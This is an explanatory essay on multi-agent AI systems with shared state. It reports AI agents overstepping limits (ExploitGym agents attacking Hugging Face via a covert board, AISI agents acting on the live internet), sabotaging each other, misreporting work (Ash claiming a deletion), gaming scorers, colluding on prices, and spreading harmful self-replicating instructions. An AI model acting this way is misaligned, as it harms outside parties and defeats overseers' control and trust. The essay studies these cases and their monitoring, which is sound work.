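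The agents resisted many attacks. One refused to broadcast instructions to other agents, whether these arrived as encoded text, inside an image or as fake system commands. Another refused to edit stored emails directly, even though it shared a disk with the mail server. Shapira and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from such successes, because several researchers had failed to impersonate an owner before one of them found a method that worked.

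### Ideas that agents pass on themselves

A person had to keep rewriting the constitution. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that spread without further help, because an agent that adopts one also tries to pass it on. To produce these ideas, they had a language model rewrite a set of candidate texts over many generations and kept the texts that spread best.

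In their first setting, six coding agents worked through a list of tasks in a shared folder. One agent started with the idea and could only send private messages, while the rest could also write files and memory notes. The researchers counted an agent as converted only if its final memory file clearly promoted the idea.

Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to protecting whales, spread among agents running on most of the models tested. The idea that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. When the first agent could reach only one other agent, the idea usually spread no further.

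The second setting tested whether an idea could persist without a continuing conversation. Agents met in pairs and exchanged messages, then the harness erased their context windows, leaving only their files. Here the ideas were instructions, ranging from creating a text file with an advertisement to deleting a user's files. If each meeting converts the other agent with probability *p*, the idea spreads faster and faster when every carrier meets more than 1/*p* new agents.

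The value of *p* depended heavily on where the carrier had stored the idea. Carriers that had put it in the file that the harness loads into the context window at the start of every session converted 55 per cent of the agents they met, so two meetings each would be enough for the number of carriers to grow. Carriers that had put it in another file converted only 17 per cent and would need six meetings each. Most of their failures occurred because they never mentioned the idea in the next session. Automatic loading makes Cursor's Field Guide and Claude Code's memory directories convenient, but this evidence suggests that it also makes them the most effective places for a bad instruction.

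Adding a short warning about self-replicating ideas to agents' instructions made the agents in the second setting completely immune. The warning still worked when the researchers bred new texts to get around it, and some warned agents even persuaded carriers to clean up their files. Agents with tasks to do spread the ideas less, often because they forgot the ideas. The same breeding method failed almost entirely in a replica of a social network for agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the danger is real but limited for now.

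Anderson suggests that their result may reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would really emerge and spread among agents. He also describes a second route, in which something in an environment shared by many agents, such as a company's main code repository, makes them misbehave. It could affect all of them at once, without any agent having to persuade another. A warning against persuasive messages would probably do little to prevent that.

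Two other results suggest a warning may not always be enough. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) found that models playing three-player games drifted towards antisocial behaviour, and that repeating their original instructions often made the drift worse. This may be because the repeated instructions, unlike the successful warning, did not name the threat. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), agents left harmful goals for their successors. An auditing model reduced the share of goals passed on from 71 to 34 per cent. When memory was removed altogether, agents still passed on 11 per cent through ordinary files.

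### When the answer is no longer the whole output

A node in a message-only tree produces an answer and nothing else. A node with tools also leaves the world in a new state, which can be written *s*′:

(answer, *s*′) = *F*(*q*, *a*₁, … , *aₖ*, *s*).

A parent that receives only the answer has to take *s*′ on trust. The two can differ greatly, as in another case that Shapira and colleagues describe. A researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so it reset its entire email setup after the researcher had twice approved doing so. It then reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's server. Ash had also lost its own access to email, and its owner had to reinstall the software by hand.

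Any agent that relied on Ash's report would have started with false information about the system. An agent's actions can also continue after it has stopped monitoring them. When a researcher asked Ash to keep a file's timestamp up to date and watch for changes, Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and said the setup was complete.

Ought foresaw that nodes with direct access to outside systems would interfere with each other. For example, suppose an online shop stores its prices in dollars, and its test database holds three orders for $10, $20 and $30. An orchestrator gives two subagents separate jobs.

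- The tester runs two tests. The first checks that the orders add up to $60. The second adds an order for $40 and checks that the total is now $100.
- The converter changes the shop's prices from dollars to cents. It multiplies every stored price by 100 and then installs a new version of the program, which stores new prices in cents and divides totals by 100 before showing them.

If either subagent finishes before the other starts, both tests pass. Now suppose they work at the same time.

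1. The tester runs the first test. The program adds 10, 20 and 30 and shows $60, so the test passes.
2. The converter multiplies the stored prices, which become 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000.
3. The tester runs the second test. The old program is still in place, so it stores the new order as 40 and shows a total of $6,040. The test fails.
4. The converter installs the new program and reports that the conversion is complete.

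| Order of work | First test (expects $60) | Second test (expects $100) | Prices stored at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester finishes first | $60 | $100 | 1,000; 2,000; 3,000; 4,000 |
| Converter finishes first | $60 | $100 | 1,000; 2,000; 3,000; 4,000 |
| Both work at once | $60 | $6,040 | 1,000; 2,000; 3,000; 40 |
| A reviewer then reruns the tester | $60.40 | $100.40 | 1,000; 2,000; 3,000; 40; 4,000 |

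Both subagents did their jobs and reported honestly, but neither mentioned the fault, which is that an order was stored as 40 cents instead of 40 dollars. The orchestrator learns that adding an order breaks the total, and it may well assign a third subagent to repair code that works.

Replay makes matters worse. The reviewer sees the first test fail, although it passed in the original run, and the second fail with a different number. The rerun also adds another order to the database, so the next reviewer will get different results again. In the earlier example of two children sharing a register, a reviewer who knew what the doubling child had read could at least recompute its reply safely, but rerunning this node changes the database.

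A team can recover if somebody saved a copy of the test database. If the same thing happened in the real shop and a customer paid for a $10 order between steps 2 and 4, the old program would charge $1,000. Restoring the database would correct the stored price, but it would not refund the customer or recall the receipt.

### Identical agents in the same place

Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same choices. This can be harmless when they work in isolation, but agents that share state can get in each other's way when they take the same action in the same place. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a project to build a game, 18 of them chose the same name for the branch they created in the code repository.

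In another experiment, agents had to send jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place about 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Checking often is reasonable for an agent working alone, but it failed here because all the agents did it.

Larger versions of the game project all produced bad games, but they show how different models handle conflicting edits. With 80 agents and 12 hours, the teams running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 sets of changes but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview teams merged most of their work, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while also working on files that other agents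 had written.

### Three migrations of one backend

Those agents had compatible goals. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which it deliberately gave agents conflicting goals. It assigned three instances of the same Claude model to migrate a single Python backend (the server side of an application), each to a different programming language, so no result could satisfy all three sets of instructions. Each instance worked from its own virtual machine, and the backend ran on a fourth. At first, no instance knew about the others.

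Anthropic ran this 120 times for each model, for four hours each time. The models included Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Instances of every model soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly found and stopped the others' processes. Some planted harmful code and disguised it as another agent's.

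Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by outcome. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to resolve the conflict. The remaining runs never settled.

- With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce.
- With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours.
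- With Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models, most runs settled within two hours.

In some runs with the Mythos models that ended in a truce, one agent had first locked the others out and only later restored their access. Anthropic found that more capable models were not always more cooperative, and that they could take forceful action faster.

The agents often resolved their conflict through the same systems they had been fighting over. They left apologies in text files or in the descriptions of their code changes, removed their harmful programs and asked for a human to step in. In several runs with Mythos 5, they agreed to a performance contest between the languages. In one of these, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The other two accepted defeat and gave up their assigned migrations, which ended the fighting but meant that the agents had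 decided among themselves which instructions to drop.

Anthropic built the conflict into the experiment, so the results show how agents respond to a conflict, not how often one arises. Anthropic took the idea from behaviour it had seen in real use, but gave no details. Anderson expects the problem to grow if training makes agents more eager to finish their tasks, because smaller mistakes in their instructions could then start a conflict, even in a team meant to cooperate. In a message-only tree, the same three instructions would have produced three translated backends, and whoever asked for them would have had to choose one.

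## Does shared state let agents see and plan beyond their own part?

In a message-only tree, a node can plan across the whole task only if the nodes above it pass down enough information about it. Shared state could remove this limit by giving nodes global context, meaning information about the whole task or about other nodes' work that their parents did not pass on. A shared folder alone doesn't guarantee this, because agents may ignore it or use it only to store finished work. Three tests determine whether a shared folder has given agents global context.

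1. Path: information reaches a node by a path that avoids its parent.
2. Persistence: the information outlives the node that wrote it.
3. Adoption: nodes use the information to adopt plans that no parent gave them.

The message-only formula fails for any system that meets the first test. If the system also meets the second, stopping an agent no longer removes what it contributed. The third test is directly relevant to the no-planner claim. In all three tests, a node's parent is whatever gave it its task, which may be another agent or a program that a person wrote.

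An agent can meet the first two tests without meeting the third. The hospital agent that misapplied "last year" took a rule from an earlier user's conversation, but it was still trying to answer its own user. Carlini's compiler agents read notes and code from sessions that had already ended, and they chose their own tasks, but Carlini had told them to choose.

### A message board that OpenAI did not set up

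In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents at once. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data from a target program by using one specified flaw in it. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later investigated on OpenAI's premises. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through the package store from which they all installed software. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

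The messages clearly let agents see beyond their own part. An agent's instructions covered only its own task, but on the board it could learn what hundreds of others were trying, which of them had the same task and what had already failed. The agent that started the board had concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked for ideas in its first message. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Of the messages that the investigators could sort by type, about half contained information or ideas and more than a quarter were requests. Only about 5 per cent were explicit coordination, such as plans, claims to a task or orders to wait.

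About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same task found the board. It had a much larger budget left, and it asked the first agent for its notes. The first agent replied with a file of findings and unfinished projects. The file showed that the first agent had already inspected a certain piece of code, so the second agent did not inspect it again. Nobody had arranged this handover, whereas Ought's relay players left notes for each other in a relay that Ought had organised, using a document it had supplied.

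An agent's working environment sometimes reset, which returned the agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. Some agents began to keep copies of their notes there, so they could recover their work even when they no longer remembered writing the notes.

Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same time, probably because something outside their runs shut them down. All eleven agents that an analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by then. Other agents kept using the board, and after 13 July a later group rediscovered it and adopted one of the first group's conventions.

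Wijk and colleagues never saw an agent successfully change or delete a message. In that respect the board resembled the immutable data that Ought and Christiano wanted. But the list of messages kept growing, so agents that opened it later saw messages that earlier agents had not. Immutable data keep a node's input fixed only if the parent also decides which data the node sees.

OpenAI had erased an earlier board on 6 July, when it replaced the package store, but new agents had built another by 8 July. OpenAI's agents had used such boards during training since May, so the habit may have persisted in the model after the messages were gone.

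### An orchestrator that nobody appointed

The agent that inherited the notes became a coordinator. It noticed that many agents were duplicating each other's work and sent out hundreds of assignments, and agents that accepted one often passed parts of it to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received assignments that traced back to this coordinator, though with so few agents sampled, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 49 per cent. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the coordinator sent about 20 per cent of all assignments at first and about 5 per cent by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active.

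Agents that OpenAI had launched separately had therefore formed something like a tree of orchestrators and subagents. The coordinator assigned work much like a parent in such a tree, and the other agents were now helping it as well as whoever had set their original tasks. Unlike an ordinary parent, however, it had no authority from OpenAI over the other agents, and its projects conflicted with their instructions. The agents had been instructed to use only the specified flaw, but the projects were meant to get a passing score some other way.

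Some agents put assignments ahead of their own tasks. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own results. One agent agreed, then tried to delay its experiment by two hours. Another agent told it to honour its commitment, and it apparently went ahead.

These sacrifices were often smaller than they sound, because many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances. The agent that first proposed a certain kind of experiment had more to lose, and it cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting because it judged that the risk to its score outweighed what the others would learn.

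Orders played a smaller part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had a model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag their reasons, with several allowed per agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the benchmark's automated scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
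| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| A reset of its target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check the tags in detail. If the tags are roughly right, three quarters of these agents joined without citing an assignment, after finding a project on the board that looked useful for a problem they already had. That still meets the third test, because the plan came from other agents and not from whoever set their tasks.

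Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent took part, though some only briefly. Many recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One continued anyway, reasoning that its task was impossible and that it had "peers doing it". An isolated agent could have discovered that its task was impossible, but not what its peers were doing.

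Agents also began to treat the board as an authority. One agent wanted to email a stranger to ask for access to some data and first asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. Agents could thus use the board to restrain each other as well as to share plans, much as Doug's warning had reached Mira. But a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

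### Separate runs on impossible tasks

The incident occurred when isolation failed between separate runs, each with its own task. No parent agent was waiting for a reply or able to notice that a run had changed course. The incident is therefore only indirect evidence about subagents that share files while working on a common job.

The benchmark also gave many agents a reason to look beyond the specified flaw. Its authors estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks cannot be completed with it, and agents usually found the board while already looking for a way to cheat. The 1,200 were a small, self-selected part of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, so the fact that nearly all the board's established users joined the attack is weak evidence of what the rest would have done.

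The choice of model matters too. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which may explain why they accepted requests from strangers. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this, and they used AI agents that were often unreliable for most of their analysis.

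These limits affect the third test much more than the first two. Whatever the agents' motives, messages passed between runs that OpenAI meant to isolate, and they remained after the agents that wrote them had stopped. Adoption, however, depends on the agent reading the messages, and one with a solvable task and no training in collaboration might have read the same messages and continued with its own task.

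### Messages left in public

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described a second case in its *Incident Report*. AISI had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, and in ten of these runs agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and materials, which later agents found and used.

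This meets the first two tests even though the evaluator's systems contained no shared store. Stopping the run did not remove the messages, and AISI had to work with GitHub to clean up what the agent had left behind. The case for adoption is weaker than in July because the later agents used someone else's materials on a challenge they already had, rather than taking on a new plan.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge seem impossible to the agent within the rules. But some agents took unsanctioned actions even when they had the instructions they needed, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's research model can't be either, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions AISI recorded, though most of the 19 arose from one agent's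 sustained activity.

### Forty-five agents and a forum

An experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026 suggests that sharing can add only a little to what a team of agents gets done, even if it gives them a much wider view. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and the same prompt, which asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code.

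With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (about 9.9 per million), while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million (about 3.2 per million). However, Anthropic had told the independent agents to look in the core code, and roughly half of the group's finds were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable for the tokens they used. If exactly half of the group's finds were in the core code, the group would still be ahead, at about 4.9 per million tokens, but a gap of that size between two runs is weak evidence of a real difference.

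The comparison also changed two things at once, because the group had a forum and could search anywhere, while the independent agents had no forum and were told where to look. Anthropic would have needed a third set of agents, free to search anywhere but without a forum, to find out which difference mattered. The group missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Telling agents where to look evidently led some of them to code that the group had skipped or searched less well.

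The forum still gave the July agents global context, whether or not this increased their output. Agents shared findings without going through a parent, built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic had given them the forum for coordination, so they were using it as intended, and the use was harmless.

The small gain matters to a designer deciding whether sharing is worth its risks. Searching for flaws is easy to divide, and an agent that misses one does not undermine the other agents' work, so working in isolation may do little harm. Anthropic expects specialised, coordinated groups to overtake independent search. The case for sharing is already stronger in projects such as Carlini's, where the parts depend on each other.

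### The same board, understood differently

Access to a shared store does not give agents a shared understanding of its contents. About a day after the first message on the July board, its list of top-level entries had reached 14 megabytes. At four characters per token, that is about 3.5 million tokens, many times what fits in GPT-5's context window.

To cope with the volume, one agent created a mailbox for its own messages, but nobody wrote to it. Five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently without seeing the first mailbox. Other agents noticed the second mailbox and copied it, so the convention spread.

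Shared rules also had mixed results. In one team, one agent was responsible for a file that the others needed, and only that agent was supposed to write to it. The file vanished while that agent was silent. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It checked what the team had done during an earlier absence, announced a countdown and restored the file. The agent in charge thanked it on returning. Elsewhere, an agent invited others to veto a risky step but waited only about 40 seconds for replies. Another asked others to hold off, but somebody overwrote its work anyway.

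Agents could also agree on something false. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the data their tasks required. They thought this data was useless because they had read the benchmark's paper and inferred that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject data obtained in the wrong way. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI ran no such check, so agents could have got a perfect score by submitting what they had. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways around the check they expected.

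Agents did use the board to correct some other errors. After some agents reported counterexamples to a theory about why their environments were resetting, others dropped it, and they quickly rejected a false prediction of the next wave of resets. Agents could check both claims against their own experience, whereas an agent learned how its work would be scored only after its run had ended, if at all. The investigators concluded that the agents had reached some milestones together that even a long-running agent probably could not have reached alone. They could not tell how much of the coordination had helped and how much had been a distraction.

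Sometimes a group has all the facts it needs but never puts them together. Anthropic tested this by asking groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, and each of the deciding facts was known to only one agent. After discussion, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while groups running on the other models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The difficulty was recognising which facts mattered and giving them enough weight against an apparent consensus.

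Agents that run on the same model start with much shared understanding, which can make up for limited communication. The first request for help on the July board was a few words with almost no context, yet agents often seemed to understand such messages at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If so, they understood the messages mostly through knowledge they already shared. A length limit, such as Ought's 400 characters, would then restrict two copies of one model less than it would restrict two agents that share less knowledge.

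Agents may not need to send each other messages to coordinate. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Anthropic then removed every direct means of communication, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings that described no plan.

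## Can people inspect what agents share?

Inspecting a shared store involves four tasks, and some are much harder than others. This is true even of the July board, where the messages were text and stayed after the agents that wrote them had stopped. The hospital agent's stored rule that "last year" means the past 12 months illustrates these tasks.

- Reading. A person can open the record and understand the rule in a few seconds.
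- Authorship. A reviewer has to find out which run stored the rule and whose preference it was.
- Influence. The reviewer has to find every later answer that used the rule, and work out whether the answer would have been different without it.
- Integrity. The reviewer has to know that the memory still holds everything the agent wrote, in its original form, and that the agent kept no notes elsewhere.

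Investigating the July incident required attempting all four on a very large scale. Wijk and two colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of model credits, which OpenAI supplied for free.

### Twenty million entries

Agents wrote on the board by creating directories in the package store and using the directory names as messages. OpenAI's copy of that part of the store held about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million of them started with "zz", a prefix that agents gave their messages and that put them at the top of the list. Most of these were fragments of files that agents had cut into hundreds or thousands of pieces, because a directory name can hold only a short text. The investigators grouped the fragments and ended up with about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages.

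The other 18.8 million entries were not in the researchers' dataset. They examined these with help from an OpenAI researcher and concluded that the entries did not look like deliberate communication.

One person spending ten seconds on each message could read all 63,000 in about 175 hours, but might not understand them. Agents wrote in a dense shorthand, and Wijk and colleagues found many messages hard to interpret without knowing what the writer had been doing. They mistook one recurring label for a phase of a project, and learned only on their last visit that it was an agent's name. The files were even harder to interpret. The investigators decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 files they had firmly identified, and ran or looked inside far fewer.

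About 1,300 transcripts recorded what the writers had been doing, and many were millions of tokens long. Even if the average were only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to read them all.

AI agents did most of the transcript reading. The investigators ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents or trying to alert a human. In each search, a model read every transcript one context window at a time and picked out the relevant passages. Other agents then wrote up the results, which came to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators checked what they could by hand. They had little time to read the results of the searches on large joint projects and team structures, both of which bear directly on group behaviour.

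The AI analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive.

The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught one. Anderson's advice to monitor agents with a different model also applies here. The investigators still think they could not have done the work in the time available without AI help, but they are less sure of their conclusions than they would be if the incident had been small enough to read by hand.

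### Matching messages to their authors

Anyone on the board could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an unintended action. Agents then began to sign messages cryptographically. Each signing agent published a key that others could use to check that later messages came from the key's publisher. By the end of that day 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, less than 1 per cent of the traffic. Agents also cannot tell from a signature which run holds the key, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

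The investigators therefore relied on the transcripts, which show an agent writing and sending its messages. To find out how often they could identify which agent wrote a message, they picked 100 messages at random from the week of the incident and had an AI analyst search every transcript for the action that wrote each one.

| Result of the search | Messages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Found the author and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
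| Found a likely author but not the action | 6 |
| Found no author | 1 |

From this, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, and that the transcripts recorded a little over 90 per cent of it. The sample broadly supports these conclusions, but it is small. Even if all six of the analyst's likely attributions are correct, 99 out of 100 is compatible with a true share of just under 95 per cent. For messages that can be matched to an action, 93 out of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 86 to 97 per cent.

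The same check had exposed a serious gap in the transcripts two visits into the investigation. At the time, the investigators had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They could find the author of only three of 15 sampled messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 such messages and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then ran a simple search for any agent that had used the board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

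With the fuller set, they could confirm that a name on the board usually belonged to one agent throughout, and work out the order of events in the large joint projects. A reviewer who stopped at 285 transcripts would have had plenty of vivid material but could not have known from the transcripts alone that most of the activity was missing.

### Who read a message, and did it matter?

A message's readers are harder to find than its author, because there may be hundreds of them. A log of which agents opened the board would be of limited help, because an agent that opened the full list received thousands of messages at once and may have used one or none of them.

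The researchers had a model pick the ten messages in each context window that mattered most to the agent reading them and the five most important messages that agent wrote. They counted a reading only if the agent responded substantially to the message. The model rated each reading from 1 to 5 by how much the agent then changed what it was doing. The researchers matched the two lists to build a database of messages with known writers and readers.

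The database was useful but rough. It contained about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, compared with 63,000 on the board. Some were duplicates, and a larger number were probably messages that agents had tried and failed to post. The database also left out any message that changed an agent's behaviour without a visible reaction.

Influence also depends on timing, since an agent can't respond to a message before it exists. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators estimated the time of each action from moments when an agent had seen a clock. They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent within five minutes, but the worst was off by nine hours. Predictions were least reliable near the start or end of a transcript and where the agent had rarely seen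 a clock.

### A record with gaps

Agents also communicated in other parts of the package store and through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the unsanctioned communication that passed through the store. The investigators found this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully. Most of the transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because an agent's recent history disappeared when its environment reset. Agents had also deliberately altered some of the records.

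OpenAI made the copy of the board on 20 July, a week after the period under investigation. By then agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran the package store, which probably made it fairly easy to edit old messages. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone did, but they cannot rule it out.

Readers outside OpenAI can check even less. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. The private version contains more than a hundred verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the published one. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

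### Naming the agent at fault

The July investigation had no known answers to check its tracing against, so nobody can say how often the tracing was right. Experiments on smaller teams do have known answers. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 teams of agents. An algorithm generated every team except Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents.

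Three experts labelled each failure with its decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, even though the longest log had only 130 steps. Before discussing their labels, the experts were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same errors in three ways: by reading the whole log at once, by judging one step at a time, or by repeatedly choosing the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for naming the agent responsible, with an average accuracy of 53.5 per cent. Judging one step at a time was best for naming the exact step, but was right only 14.2 per cent of the time. On the longest logs, all three methods almost never named the right step. When results were combined across logs, however, all three correctly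 identified the member of Magentic-One that made decisive errors most often.

Later results are much better. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) compared eight methods, including versions of these three, on 1,228 failures. The paper's own method estimates which earlier steps each decision relied on, checks how the decision used them, and then judges the whole log using those findings. The table compares that method's results with the best result in each column from the three methods using GPT-4o. In every row, the model had the log but not the correct answer to the team's task.

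| Method | Failures | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Generated teams | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Random choice | Magentic-One | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Best of three, 2025 | Generated teams | 51.1 | 16.6 |
| Best of three, 2025 | Magentic-One | 53.4 | 8.8 |
| BLADE, 2026 | Generated teams | 66.7 | 54.0 |
| BLADE, 2026 | Magentic-One | 58.6 | 31.0 |
| BLADE, 2026 | Magentic-One, planted errors | 84.0 | 80.9 |

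Most of the progress seems to come from the underlying model. When reading the whole log at once, GPT-4o found the right step in 13.5 per cent of the generated teams' failures, and the model that Guo and colleagues used found it in 50 per cent. BLADE added another four percentage points. The last two rows suggest that planted errors are much easier to find than natural ones, though the two sets may differ in other ways, such as the length of the logs.

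Dividing work among agents also seems to make faults harder to trace. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests only on failures by teams of agents, because methods already score near the maximum on the single-agent failures in the same collection.

To find errors in shared information, people need to know how each agent used it as well as where it came from. In one of BLADE's examples, a program correctly reported Braintree and Honolulu as the birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. A record of sources alone would trace that wrong answer back to a correct result. When Guo and colleagues gave their model only the links between steps, its accuracy rose on some sets of failures and fell slightly on another. When they added findings about how each agent had used its source, accuracy rose by a further 2.4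 to 3.4 points on all four sets they tested.

Checking every possible link quickly becomes impractical, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of steps. A log of 130 steps has 8,385 pairs, while the 63,000 messages on the July board have almost two billion. BLADE checks only the most likely links and reports an estimated cost of about $1.90 for all 1,228 failures. But almost all of those logs fitted into 32,000 tokens. A single July transcript could be a hundred times as long, and the July agents worked at the same time instead of taking turns.

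The answer key is based on the assumption that each failure has one culprit. If the hospital agent gives a wrong count, the fault could lie with the run that stored the rule without recording whose it was, or with the run that applied it to someone else. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore has experts label failures from several perspectives. This represents ambiguous cases more fairly, but even better methods may then never agree on a single culprit.

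### Why a transcript cannot settle influence

All these methods rely on reading a log after the event. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that this cannot separate what caused a failure from what was merely present. In a collection of attacks on agents that they examined, 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks arrived through responses from online services. But the designers had built 84.6 per cent of the tasks that way, so the first figure doesn't show that agents trust such responses too much.

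Their alternative is to run the experiment. For the hospital agent, it would go roughly like this.

1. Restore the agent and its surroundings to the moment before it searched its memory.
2. Let it continue several times with the rule in memory and several times without it.
3. Compare the answers. If the agent counts 2 patients with the rule and 0 without it, the rule made the difference.

Restoring an earlier state exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and continued each one with a fixed program in place of a language model. Copies restored from the same saved state always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved states left out the random number generator's position.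 Once the researchers saved that as well, every copy matched the original.

A reviewer who compared the copies only with each other would have thought the replay was perfect. The final grades would not have revealed the problem either, because they were the same in every run. Exact replay may be impossible with a model that runs on its developer's servers, in which case the reviewer has to compare many runs with the item to many without it.

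Shared state makes the rule's influence harder to measure. Suppose the rule had also led another agent to correct a table that the hospital agent later read. Deleting the rule from memory would leave the changed table in place, so the experiment would measure only part of the rule's influence. To measure all of it, the reviewer would have to rerun both agents from a point before anyone stored the rule. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the method in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) replays a run to the suspected step, changes the input and covers the next three steps. That is too few to show the effect of a note that matters only when another agent opens it the next day.

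### The board as evidence

Shared state arguably makes agents easier to inspect. Agents that coordinate through files and boards have to write down their plans, and the text remains after the run ends. The July board, for example, was one of the two main sources of evidence about what the agents had done. Agents that reach the same plan without discussing it leave no comparable record, as when Anthropic's sellers matched each other's prices without a private channel.

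The board also gave the investigators a second record to check the transcripts against. They discovered that their early transcripts covered only about 30 per cent of the activity because the board held messages whose authors were missing from those transcripts. In the later sample, two of the 100 messages came from a stretch of one agent's work that a reset had removed from its transcript but not from the board.

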